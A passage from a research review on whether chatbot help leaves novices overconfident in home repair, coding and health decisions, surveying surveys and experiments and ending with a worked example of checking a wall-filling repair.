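Chatbot use therefore does not always inflate people's sense of their own skill. Further evidence comes from *Beyond Access*, where statistics students were less often overconfident after practising with a chatbot. The evidence suggests that people can overrate their unaided ability, as the Turkish students did, when they copy answers and nothing shows them what they failed to learn. But when people know they will have to work without the chatbot, they can take that into account in judging their ability.

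### Practising more without judging better

The notes in the experiment by Maier and colleagues were meant to make people aware of what they were handing over to the assistant, but never included advice to use it less. An AI model wrote each note from the record of the person's requests. The note described how they had used the assistant and which parts of the working they had or hadn't practised, then suggested something to notice about their own understanding on the next problem. A bar showed where the work fell between "All with you" and "Mostly the assistant".

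People who got the notes asked for a complete answer to a problem about 5 percentage points less often and scored about 5 points higher on the test. Both differences were significant on the researchers' planned one-sided tests, though the second only just. The main change was in what people did after asking for a complete answer. People with notes asked for another on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without them.

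With the notes, people did about as well as those who had practised without AI, but not clearly better. The points made people use the assistant less often, but did not significantly reduce requests for complete answers or improve test scores.

The notes didn't improve people's predictions or their discrimination. This is surprising, because the researchers had designed the notes to help people judge how much they were really practising. It may be easier to get someone to do more of the work than to make them a better judge of the result. A six-problem test is also a coarse measure of self-knowledge. Nearly half the participants got everything right or everything wrong, so the researchers couldn't calculate discrimination for them.

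### From fractions to taps

Most adults in the fraction experiments already knew how to do fractions, whether they used a chatbot or worked alone. Those who used one could lose some of their accuracy or patience. A novice who replaces a tap with a chatbot's help starts with almost no skill, so even if they learn very little from the job, they may end up slightly more able than before.

Research on consultants may be a closer match than the fraction experiments. Shen and Tamkin cite work by Wiles and colleagues in which AI helped consultants without a technical background do data science, but the improvement disappeared once they no longer had the AI. Wiles and colleagues compared it to an exoskeleton, a powered frame that makes the wearer stronger only while they have it on. The danger for people like these is mistakenly believing they have gained a skill, rather than losing one they had.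 The fraction experiments are poorly suited to detecting that belief because people have had years to judge how good they are at fractions.

A chatbot can do a whole fraction problem for someone, but a person fitting a tap still has to do the handwork, so they practise that part. They can hand over the thinking, such as working out why the tap leaks, which part to buy and what to do if it still drips. The programmers' weakness at finding faults suggests that the loss of skill would show up here. A person could become quite handy with a wrench and still not know what to do when the next tap is a different type.

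The limited evidence from practical work is mixed. The dental students did better in a simulator after using ChatGPT alongside videos. But Maier and colleagues cite a study in which experienced doctors, after months of using AI during bowel examinations, found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. That study was observational, the AI wasn't a chatbot, and the doctors were experts, so it is more relevant to losing an existing skill than to falsely believing you have gained a new one.

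The delay is probably the biggest difference. The fraction and programming experiments tested people within minutes of practice, when they could still remember how much help they'd had. A tap may not need replacing again for ten years. By then the person will probably have forgotten most of the steps but may well remember having done the job.

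## Home repair, software and health

Millions of people already act on chatbot advice at home, where nobody checks the result. The evidence on how well they do is uneven. Evidence on home repair comes mostly from surveys, the best-known software experiment used an early AI model, and most health research uses written cases instead of real patients.

### What people say about their repairs

Aviva's *AI meets DIY* describes a survey of 2,002 UK adults that the insurer commissioned in late 2025. Half had used AI for advice on home repairs or installations. About 70% said they had solved the problem, 7% said they hadn't, and 83% were willing to use AI again.

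That success rate covers jobs of very different difficulty. About 15% had used AI to help change a lightbulb, 14% to hang a picture, 12% to change a tap, 10% to rewire a light fitting or replace a socket, and 8% to repair or replace a fuse box or circuit breaker. These are probably percentages of the people who had used AI, since Aviva's total for plumbing is 58% and only half of all respondents had used AI at all. Aviva doesn't give a success rate for each job, so the overall rate could be high even if many of the fuse box repairs failed.

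A bigger problem is that people reported their own success, which is the very judgement in doubt. A badly tightened joint under a tap may hold for months before it leaks. Suppose T is the true share of successful repairs and h is the share of failures that people haven't noticed by the time of the survey. If nobody mistakes a success for a failure, the share who report success is

$$R = T + (1-T)\,h, \quad\text{so}\quad T = \frac{R-h}{1-h}$$

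When 70% of people report success, the true success rate is 70% if people notice every failure, about 63% if they miss a fifth of failures, and 40% if they miss half. Nobody knows what share of failures people miss in home repairs. It is probably close to zero for a blocked drain and much higher for a socket that works despite a loose connection.

Aviva also reports that 13% spent between £250 and £499 fixing failed attempts, nearly twice the 7% who said they had failed. The 13% may be a share of only those who failed, in which case expensive mistakes were rare. If not, some of those who paid either didn't count their repair as a failure or were among the 23% whose outcome Aviva doesn't explain.

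Surveys disagree on how many people use AI this way. *Over 12 million UK adults rely on AI*, from the home-repair company HomeServe, put the share at 23% of UK adults in February 2025. *No room for AI when it comes to DIY* (Claims Magazine, 2025) reports research by the insurer Allianz in which only 1% said AI would be the first thing they turned to for a DIY job, a water leak or a car problem. Use probably grew during 2025, and the Allianz figure leaves out people who would ask their partner first and ChatGPT second.

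American homeowners seem fairly cautious. More than two in five told the insurer Guardian Service that they had used AI for repairs or maintenance, but 68% worried that it could mislead them. *2 in 5 Homeowners Turn to AI for Home Repair Advice*, from the Pennsylvania Association of Realtors, reports that 17% of those who asked for advice followed it fully, 74% followed it partly and 9% ignored it. Among those who followed it at least partly, 44% said they had saved money and 7% that they had spent more.

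Following only some of a chatbot's advice isn't necessarily safer than following all of it. A novice might skip testing whether a circuit is dead because it seems fussy. To pick the right steps to skip, they have to tell good advice from bad, which chatbot users did poorly in the logic and quiz experiments.

Advice to wait may be riskier than advice to act, because it gives people nothing to check. Woo reports in *Home Repair Advice from AI Cuts Costs 47%, Experts Warn of Risks* that, in the same survey, about one in four delayed calling an expert when AI labelled a problem "non-urgent". Waiting was probably often the right decision, as with a dripping tap, but a problem such as a damp patch on the ceiling may be more urgent than it looks.

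mycar's *Mobility Index 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,025 Australian vehicle owners by a chain of car-service centres, came closer to measuring confidence itself. According to Eco News' *New research from mycar reveals Australians are turning to AI*, 21% said AI had made them more comfortable replacing windscreen wipers or changing tyres, and 12% said it had made them feel comfortable replacing brake pads. A third trusted AI recommendations at least as much as a technician's. The added confidence is probably warranted for wipers, because the job is easy and drivers would notice a mistake the next time it rained. For brake pads, it depends on how well these people would fit them, which the survey couldn't measure. mycar loses business when people service their own cars, so it has a reason to stress the danger.

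Many people felt ready for risky repairs before chatbots existed. Tubefilter's *UK Study* (2014) describes a survey of more than 2,100 people by the charity Electrical Safety First, in which 39% said they would feel confident rewiring a small appliance from instructions they found online. Six per cent had damaged their homes after following internet advice. In the Allianz research, 42% of homeowners had had a DIY disaster, and 26% of respondents blamed "misguided self-confidence". Forty-eight per cent said they had tried the job themselves because they had done it successfully before, though some may have forgotten how.

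Professional repairs also go wrong. Citizens Advice's *Home repair problems hit one in four homeowners* reports that a quarter of homeowners had problems with their most recent repair job, including unsafe or unfinished work and disputes with traders. These surveys ask different questions, so their failure rates can't be compared directly with Aviva's. But they do show that a few failures among AI users wouldn't prove that AI made things worse.

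### An extension cord in Queensland

Harry Booth's *Bunnings addresses 'illegal advice' from its AI chatbot* (Inside Retail, 2025) describes the clearest public incident involving repair advice, though it didn't involve an injury. A customer in Queensland asked the Australian hardware chain's chatbot how to replace the plug on an extension cord, and the chatbot gave six steps. In Queensland, only a licensed electrician may legally do that job.

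The chain's own advice site, Bunnings Workshop, lists replacing the plug on an extension lead as electrical work and tells readers never to attempt it themselves. A customer who had read that page instead of asking the chatbot would have known not to do the job. The chatbot's six steps may have been technically sound, and 14% of the AI users Aviva surveyed in Britain had changed a plug. But the steps left out a local law, and a novice following them couldn't have guessed that. Bunnings says it has strengthened its safeguards so that the chatbot refers such questions to a tradesperson.

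A low number of reported accidents is weak evidence that chatbot advice is safe. Someone who floods a kitchen while following a chatbot's instructions will call a plumber and perhaps an insurer, but has little reason to mention the chatbot to either.

Consumer groups have mostly tested chatbots on subjects other than home repair. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes how the UK group Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools in September 2025. The question closest to home repair was what to do about a builder who does a bad job. Gemini advised withholding money, but Which? says this could put the customer in breach of contract.

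Another Which? question deliberately misstated the annual allowance for an Isa, a tax-free savings account, by asking how to invest £25,000 when the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and explained how to invest the full amount, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. This matters for repairs because novices' questions often contain mistaken assumptions. For example, someone who asks how to replace the washer in a tap that has a ceramic cartridge needs to be corrected before getting instructions.

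HomeServe asked three chatbots nine questions about home maintenance, but its published comments are mainly about style. It found that ChatGPT lacked nuance in troubleshooting and that Gemini could be wordy enough to obscure the key steps. ClickOnDetroit's *Consumer Reports* (2024) describes an earlier test of five chatbots on health and safety, including a question about how many carbon monoxide detectors a home needs. In all these tests, experts assessed the chatbots' answers but didn't watch a novice try to use them.

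Electrical work shows why such a trial would need an inspector. Mark Coles of the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) says in *Most Britons believe their home is electrically safe* that "electrical faults rarely give clear warning signs". In the IET's survey, 79% of adults felt confident about the electrical safety of their homes, but only 30% had had the wiring checked by a qualified electrician in over a decade. Most of the unchecked homes may be safe, but their residents have little basis for confidence.

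Electrical Safety First's *Advice for DIYers* reports a 2016 survey of almost 1,000 electricians, in which a third had come across electric shocks caused by botched DIY and 15% had come across fires. The survey doesn't measure how often DIY wiring goes wrong, because people rarely call an electrician to look at a job that seems fine.

### Code that works but isn't secure

Software can have similarly hidden faults, and at least one experiment has compared people's beliefs about their code with an expert assessment. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people five short programming tasks in which it was easy to write insecure code. One task was to write a function that adds a name and an age to a database. The obvious way to write it lets an attacker type in a command instead of a name.

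Everyone could search the web, and 33 of the 47 could also use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code that is now long out of date. Participants had to show that they could read simple code, so they weren't complete novices, and two-thirds were undergraduates. The table gives the share of people who wrote a secure answer. The figures for the last task are sums of the published categories.

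| Task | Web and AI assistant | Web only |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting and decrypting text | 21% | 43% |
| Signing a message | 3% | 21% |
| Keeping file access inside one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Adding a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Turning a number into text, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks than a group that had the web, but on average they rated their answers as more secure on all five. This combination of lower performance and higher confidence is what people fear from chatbots.

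The evidence is weaker than the paper's fame suggests. Only 14 people worked without the assistant, so each accounts for 7 percentage points in the table. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and allowed for experience, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant as without it, but the result just missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.056). The plausible range runs from about a quarter of the odds without the assistant to no difference.

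Some of the most striking figures on confidence come from even fewer people. On the encryption task, participants whose code the researchers classed as insecure rated its security at 3.5 out of 5 if they had used the assistant and 2.0 if they had not. But the 2.0 comes from only about two people in the smaller, unassisted group, so we can infer very little from it.

A similar experiment by Sandoval and colleagues found less harm. People who wrote C code with an AI assistant produced only 10% more security bugs than those without one, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024). The C task in the last row of the table also showed no clear harm.

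Perry and colleagues are more convincing on how the mistakes went unnoticed. One participant received message-signing code that wouldn't run, used the error message to work out what was missing, fixed it, and wrote tests, which the code passed. The code was still insecure, and the tests could not have revealed that. They gave the participant good reason to be more confident that the code ran, but not that it was secure.

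On the folder task, some people who wrote secure code had found the necessary safeguard while searching the web. Perry and colleagues suggest that people with an assistant may have searched less. Of the secure answers from people with the assistant, 87% differed substantially from anything it had suggested, so a secure result usually required some knowledge from the user.

Programmers were copying insecure code before chatbots existed, however. Perry and colleagues cite research in which 15.4% of Android apps contained code copied from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and 97.9% of those apps had vulnerabilities in the copied code. A programmer who pastes code from a forum may be just as falsely reassured when it runs.

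### Apps by people who can't read them

Current models write far better code than Codex did, and they can build a whole application from a description in ordinary language. This practice, called vibe coding, has opened programming to novices in a way that Codex never did, because people no longer have to read code to produce it.

*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reviewed 101 blog posts, forum threads and similar sources, and collected 518 first-hand accounts of vibe coding. People without a software background could quickly make something usable, but many skipped testing, accepted the code uncritically or asked the AI to check its own work. The review describes a new group of "vulnerable developers" who can build software but can't debug it. This resembles the experiment in which programmers who had used a chatbot did worst on questions about finding faults, except that the vulnerable developers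 may never have had that skill.

Descriptions that people choose to post online can't show how common any of this is. People whose apps leaked customers' details, or who built a business in a weekend, may be more likely to post than the many people with dull results. The review also can't show how people's confidence compared with the actual security of their apps.

Another paper with the same main title, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), reports that an automated security scanner found weaknesses in several of seven early versions of vibe-coded products. It also cites the security company Veracode, which found vulnerabilities in nearly half of the AI-generated code it examined. The rate was above 70% for Java and between 38% and 45% for Python, C# and JavaScript. Seven products is a very small sample, and neither result comes with a comparable figure for human beginners, who presumably also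 make security mistakes and don't always finish an app.

The comparison is awkward because most novices would have built nothing without AI, so they would have had no security holes or customers to harm. The increase in risk may come less from worse code than from more people feeling able to publish code.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) points out that security weaknesses needn't be in any single line of code. An AI agent that builds a whole application also decides how it is organised and which parts trust each other, such as whether the server accepts data from a user's browser without checking it. A novice may not know that the agent made these decisions. Asking the AI to "make it secure" might help, but the novice would then be relying on the AI's claim that the application was secure.

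### When the chatbot knows and the user still gets it wrong

*CARE-Bench* (2026) reports a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. A mistake may lead someone to stay at home with a condition that needs urgent treatment, or to spend a night in an emergency department with one that doesn't.

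In the most relevant trial, published in Nature Medicine in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked which conditions might explain the symptoms and what the patient should do. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now superseded, and the rest used any other source they liked. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Participants using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than the comparison group. The models alone chose the right course of action in about 56% of cases, while participants using them did so in fewer than 45%, again no better than the comparison group.

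A chatbot's score on a medical test is therefore a poor guide to how well a member of the public will do with it. Someone who took the model's 95% as their own chance of naming the condition would be overconfident by about 60 points, even though that figure was accurate. To benefit from the model, a person has to mention the relevant symptoms and then pick the right suggestion out of the reply, both of which doctors learn to do. So a better model won't necessarily improve its users' results by the same amount.

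A chatbot could do more of that work itself. *CARE-Bench* argues that the best reply to a vague description of symptoms may be a few targeted questions and a brief safety warning, rather than a long answer that mixes self-care, emergency signs and follow-up questions. A novice may be more impressed by the long answer, as readers were by long explanations of quiz answers.

### Do people trust bad medical answers?

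*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024, later published in NEJM AI) tested whether people can recognise a weak medical answer. GPT-3, an early language model, answered 150 questions from the public that doctors had already answered on a website. Four doctors then rated the accuracy of 56% of the AI's answers as high and 44% as low.

In one of three experiments, 96 people imagined themselves as the patient and read a selection of questions and answers without knowing who had written each one. All the ratings in the table, except those in the first row, are on a scale from 1 to 5.

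| | Doctor | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Understood the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trusted it | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |

People trusted the less accurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers and were about as willing to follow them. They also found the AI's answers easier to understand, although the answers didn't differ significantly in length or on a standard readability score. This may be because the doctors had typed quick forum replies, some with spelling mistakes and shorthand, while the AI's prose was tidier.

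The title's claim that people "over trust" these answers depends on how inaccurate the answers were, which is less clear than it looks. An answer counted as low-accuracy if three doctors marked it "maybe" accurate and the fourth marked it "yes". The doctors who set these labels apparently knew that the answers came from AI, which seems to have affected their ratings. Doctors who knew the source rated the AI's answers as significantly less accurate than the website's, but six others who didn't know it found no significant difference. If doctors who don't know the source can't tell which answers are more accurate, the public isn't obviously wrong to trust both equally.

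The more telling comparison is between accurate and less accurate AI answers. People trusted the accurate ones only slightly more. They rated their willingness to follow the advice at 4.00 for accurate answers and 3.85 for less accurate ones, so their own judgement gave them little protection against worse advice.

In another of the experiments, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, but rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5. They were about equally confident when right and when wrong. Although the task was to identify who wrote an answer rather than judge whether it was correct, the result clearly shows people feeling confident about a distinction they couldn't make.

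These experiments measured how much people trusted an answer, not how capable they felt, and the participants weren't ill and had nothing at stake. Someone with chest pain might read the same answer far more carefully, or be more eager to believe the pain was only indigestion.

### How often chatbots get health questions wrong

News reports in 2026 suggested that chatbots get about half of all health questions wrong. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026) describes a test by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues with "a total score of just over 50% correct responses". They asked five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance.

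CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* explains that the researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so the figure isn't an error rate for everyday use. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, and some people do ask loaded questions, but someone who asks how to treat a blister probably has a lower chance of getting a poor answer.

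Accounts of the test also differ on how many answers were dangerous. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Tiller estimated one in five of the *wrong* answers could cause harm. According to *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*, nearly 20% of *all* the answers were highly problematic and another 30% somewhat problematic. If "dangerous" and "highly problematic" mean the same thing, the rate of serious errors is about twice as high in the second account.

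### When the mistake shows, and who pays

Unwarranted confidence does the most damage when a novice makes a serious mistake that stays hidden and that they lack the skill to check for. Home repair, software and health each include some tasks that are safe by this standard and some that aren't, so comparing individual tasks is more useful than comparing the three subjects. The entries in this table are judgements, not measurements.

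| Task | When a mistake shows | What it can cost | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unblocking a drain | Within minutes | A plumber's bill | The novice |
| Fitting a tap | At once, or months later | Water damage | The novice in part, or a plumber |
| Replacing a socket | Perhaps only in a fault or fire | Injury, or the house | An electrician |
| Making an app's buttons work | When someone presses them | Lost time | The novice |
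| Keeping an app's data safe | When someone attacks it | Other people's privacy and money | A security specialist, or a scanner in part |
| Deciding whether to see a doctor | After hours, months or years | A wasted visit, or a missed illness | A clinician |

A loose wire or an open database gives no sign that something has gone wrong, unlike the dead cells in the Active Site trial. Because the lamp comes on or the app saves the customer's order, the person may reasonably conclude that the chatbot's advice was good, and then count the hidden failure as a success when deciding whether to try something harder.

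Health advice can mislead people even when they see the outcome, because most minor illnesses clear up anyway. Suppose 90 out of 100 coughs go away within three weeks regardless of treatment. Useless advice will appear to work 90 times out of 100, and someone who follows it for a few coughs will probably never find out that it was useless. They may also credit the advice for their recovery, and trust the chatbot more when the next cough turns out to be pneumonia. People can make the same mistake with home remedies from a neighbour or a website.

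Software differs in that the losses often fall on people other than the one taking the risk. Suppose a novice's app is worth £500 to them, and a security failure would cost them £500 and their customers another £9,500. Under the earlier formula, L/(g + L), the novice needs to be more than 50% sure that the app is secure before publishing it if they count only their own loss, and more than 95% sure if they count everyone's. A novice who is justifiably 70% sure could therefore still do a lot of harm by publishing it.

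## What brings confidence closer to ability

When a novice is 70% sure of completing a repair that similar people complete half the time, either lower confidence or greater skill would narrow the gap. Some remedies provide only one of these. Lowering confidence does harm when people are already too unsure of themselves, as the adults in the fraction experiment by Maier and colleagues were. Researchers have tested nearly all the remedies below on questions, puzzles and essays, not on practical work.

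### Answers that admit doubt

A chatbot can warn people that its answer may be wrong. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, four of them correct. For two of those groups, the researchers added a hedge to half the answers, worded in the first person for one group and impersonally for the other. Everyone could search the web.

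| | No hedges | "I'm not sure, but..." | "There is uncertainty, but..." | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Confidence in own final answer (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |

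First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by 9 points and took no extra time. People's confidence in their own answers stayed the same, so it came closer to their ability only because they did better. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. People who saw first-person hedges were about as accurate when the AI's answer was hedged (75.7%) as when it wasn't (73.6%). Apparently the hedges made them warier of the AI in general, which helps when it is wrong half the time. With a more accurate AI, the same wariness could lead people to get fewer answers right. The group with no AI did at least as well, in less time, so the hedges mostly undid harm that the AI's answers had caused.

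The way a chatbot's answer expresses confidence strongly affects whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% that began "I'm completely sure it's". These figures seem to come from only about 25 judgements per phrase, but the differences are large. Such phrases could help people a lot if they matched the chatbot's real accuracy, but could mislead them just as much if they didn't.

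Showing uncertainty with numbers and colours has worked less well. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, again right half the time. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, and another saw a score for each step of the reasoning. People's confidence in their own answers was 4.25 out of 5 without scores, 4.09 with a single score and 3.96 with a score for each step. Accuracy stayed between 62% and 66%, and neither accuracy nor the time people took changed significantly. Lower confidence may still have been an improvement, since people were fairly sure of answers that were wrong about a third of the time.

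The step-by-step scores also made people check less. They clicked a link on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% without scores, and did fewer web searches. A third group saw shading over the words with the lowest model confidence, and agreed with the AI more often than people who saw no information about uncertainty.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of one answer about a snake plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. People rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and that of answers marked low-confidence at 3.62. Whether the answer was right made about the same small difference, even though the wrong answer about the snake plant advised watering it every day.

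Interviews with eight other people suggest one reason the labels had so little effect. Some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already verified the answer, so there was no need to check it.

### When the AI declines to answer

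An AI system can also decline to answer, ideally when it is likely to be wrong. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. People chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. For about half the participants, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option on the last two decisions, when everyone got advice.

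| Switched to the AI's recommendation | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| 115 people who rated their financial skills highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The self-rated experts accepted more advice from an AI that sometimes declined to give it, and found the work less mentally demanding. When the AI always gave advice, they accepted less and less as the session went on. The other 340 people, who are closer to the novices in this report, accepted slightly less advice from the AI that sometimes declined, but that difference could be chance. They reported the same mental effort with both AIs. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that the AI's declining to advise changed the self-rated experts' confidence in their own choices compared with everyone else's.

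All the advice was sound and the AI declined at random, so the experiment can't show whether declining protects people from bad advice. In everyday use, any benefit would have to come from the wrong answers the AI withheld, and people would lose the right answers it withheld by mistake. If an AI had declined to answer the film-quiz questions, people might have been as ready to say "I don't know" as those without AI were, but nobody has tested this.

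### Answering before the AI does

People who commit to their own answer first can compare it with the AI's. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve visual puzzles. Participants first gave an answer and a confidence rating. They then saw the AI's answer, followed by an explanation of it, and could revise after seeing each.

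| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The explanation made people more confident without making them more accurate. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may also have made some of them stubborn, though the experiment can't test this because everyone committed first. For each extra point of confidence in their first answer, the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer were 42% lower. Keeping a confident answer is sensible for someone who is usually right, but these people got little more than a third of the puzzles right alone, and the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time.

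Explanations helped much more in another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which 80 people answered law-school logic questions with an AI that was right on 60% of them. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right, and those who also saw its explanations got 72.5%. The second group also corrected more of the AI's mistakes (47.5%, compared with 27.5%), but still missed more than half of them. Perhaps a flaw is easier to find in a written argument than in a description of shapes. However, each group had only 20 people.

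In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) had 398 people write an essay about the four-day working week and then, without help, look for errors in AI-written passages. One group's chatbot would discuss the subject but not draft any text until the writer had stated a position and a reason for it. Compared with people who had an ordinary chatbot, this group spent longer writing and felt that the task took more effort, but they judged the passages faster. Total time didn't differ significantly.

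Another group got the drafting feature after a delay of the same length, regardless of what they had written. They found errors about as accurately as the group that had to commit, but more slowly. Committing may therefore make people faster at judging AI text but not much more accurate. The researchers recruited the delayed group later, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

People can also question an AI's plan before accepting it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. Making people identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Participants thought it was more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step changed, but this worked less well. Asking both questions was no better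 than asking about assumptions alone, and may have been worse.

A chatbot's repair instructions are also a plan, so someone who asks "What does this assume about my tap?" might find that the steps are for a different kind of valve. This is an inference, since participants in this experiment reviewed plans for documents.

### Explaining back and working from hints

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) tested chatbots that make users do more of the thinking. The researchers randomly assigned 85 people, mostly university students, to either a standard chatbot that gave full answers straight away or one of three versions of a system called Deep3. One version, called "future-self explanation", asked users to explain in their own words what they had understood, then corrected them. Another raised counterarguments, and the third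 gave hints instead of solutions.

Participants studied an academic concept and worked on a puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, they rated their understanding and answered a question that a researcher marked. These are the averages for the concept:

| | Rated understanding (1–5) | Marked answer (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 4.65 | 1.90 |
| Explaining back | 4.32 | 2.36 |

The gap between rated and actual understanding shrinks from about 28 points to 4 when both scales are roughly converted to run from 0 to 100. About two-thirds of the reduction comes from better answers and the rest from lower ratings. The answers improved by 0.74 standard deviations, which is large, but with about 21 people per group it could still be chance (P = 0.073).

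Eleftheriou and colleagues found that the group that explained back had the closest match between rated and actual understanding, while the group that got hints had the largest learning gain. The hint group beat the standard group by 1.14 standard deviations on the coin puzzle (P = 0.002). Its advantage on the concept was 0.56 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

The researchers conclude that explaining back took more effort, and people who sent more messages in that version tended to be more frustrated. However, overall workload ratings didn't differ significantly between the four groups (P = 0.647). The researchers also report that the group explaining back finished the concept task faster than the standard group, but it is unclear from the published table which group was faster.

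The standard chatbot also gave longer answers than the others and had no buttons for quizzes or summaries, so the explaining and the hints may not account for all of the benefit. Everyone answered right after the task, while the material was fresh.

Still, Deep3 is the best evidence here that one remedy can both raise ability and bring confidence closer to it. In the fraction experiment, the notes about AI use improved people's scores but not their predictions. Paying film-quiz users for accuracy made them only slightly more willing to admit they didn't know.

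### A check before acting on a chatbot's instructions

Before starting a repair, a novice can write down how well they expect it to go, then compare that prediction with the result. A written record is useful because confidence can shift during the task. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who received AI advice gained more confidence in themselves over the course of a task than people who worked alone.

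| What to do | What experiments support | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the result, with a percentage | AI advice can raise people's confidence in themselves during a task | Keeping a record makes later predictions better |
| Try the hardest step where failure is harmless | Holding the pins lowered museum visitors' ratings of what they had learned by watching a juggler | The lower rating is more accurate, and a novice can tell which step is hardest |
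| Compare the steps with an independent standard | Looking for hidden assumptions in an AI's writing plan reduced over-reliance | The maker's instructions will expose wrong assumptions about a repair |
| Explain the steps with the chatbot closed | Explaining back narrowed the gap between rated and actual understanding in Deep3 | It also works when no chatbot corrects the explanation |
| Name the sign that means stop | Nothing directly | All of it |

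The fourth step is less reliable than it seems, because writing an explanation of the juggling barely changed the museum visitors' ratings. Nobody corrected the visitors' explanations, so a novice should compare their own with the independent standard, not with a second chatbot's answer.

Choosing a stop sign in advance makes sense because people may find it harder to give up once they have spent an afternoon on the job. Nobody has tested the five steps together, and the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues suggests that adding questions doesn't always help. For a trivial job, the first two steps are probably enough.

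### Filling a hole in a wall

In this invented example, a wall plug has pulled out of solid plaster and left a hole 2 cm wide and 1 cm deep. A chatbot advises a novice to brush out the dust, press in filler, smooth it level, sand it after an hour and paint it.

The novice decides that success means nobody can see the patch from a metre away with a lamp shining along the wall, and estimates an 80% chance of it. A good patch would save the £40 a decorator would charge, while a bad one would waste £10 of filler and time. By the earlier formula, L/(g + L), the attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10/(40 + 10), or 20%, so the novice could be badly overconfident and still be right to try.

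The hardest step is probably smoothing the filler, so the novice practises it on a hole cut in thick cardboard. The first attempt drags the filler out of the hole and the second leaves a ridge. The novice lowers the estimate to 60%, which is still well above 20%.

The novice then reads on the tub that this filler needs to go on in layers of no more than 5 mm, with two hours of drying after each. The chatbot's steps were for a different product, so the novice plans two layers.

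With the chatbot closed, the novice can explain why filler should go on in thin layers (a thick one may crack as it dries) but not why the dust has to be brushed out. The novice had planned to skip the brushing, but then reads on the tub that filler sticks poorly to loose material.

Plaster that is damp or keeps crumbling is a sign to stop, because a patch could hide a leak. Old paint can contain lead and old textured coatings can contain asbestos. If either is possible, the job is no longer low-risk, and the novice should get the surface tested before sanding.

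The finished patch has a faint ridge in the lamplight, so by the novice's own definition the repair failed. One failure doesn't show that the novice's 60% estimate was too high, because a job with a 60% chance of success fails four times in ten. Ten small jobs would be better evidence. If the novice gave each a 60% chance and only three succeeded, the estimates were probably too high, because if they were right, three or fewer successes would happen only about one time in 18.

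Repeated success with filler is weak evidence of ability in electrical work, where faults can stay hidden and a novice cannot safely practise on a live circuit.
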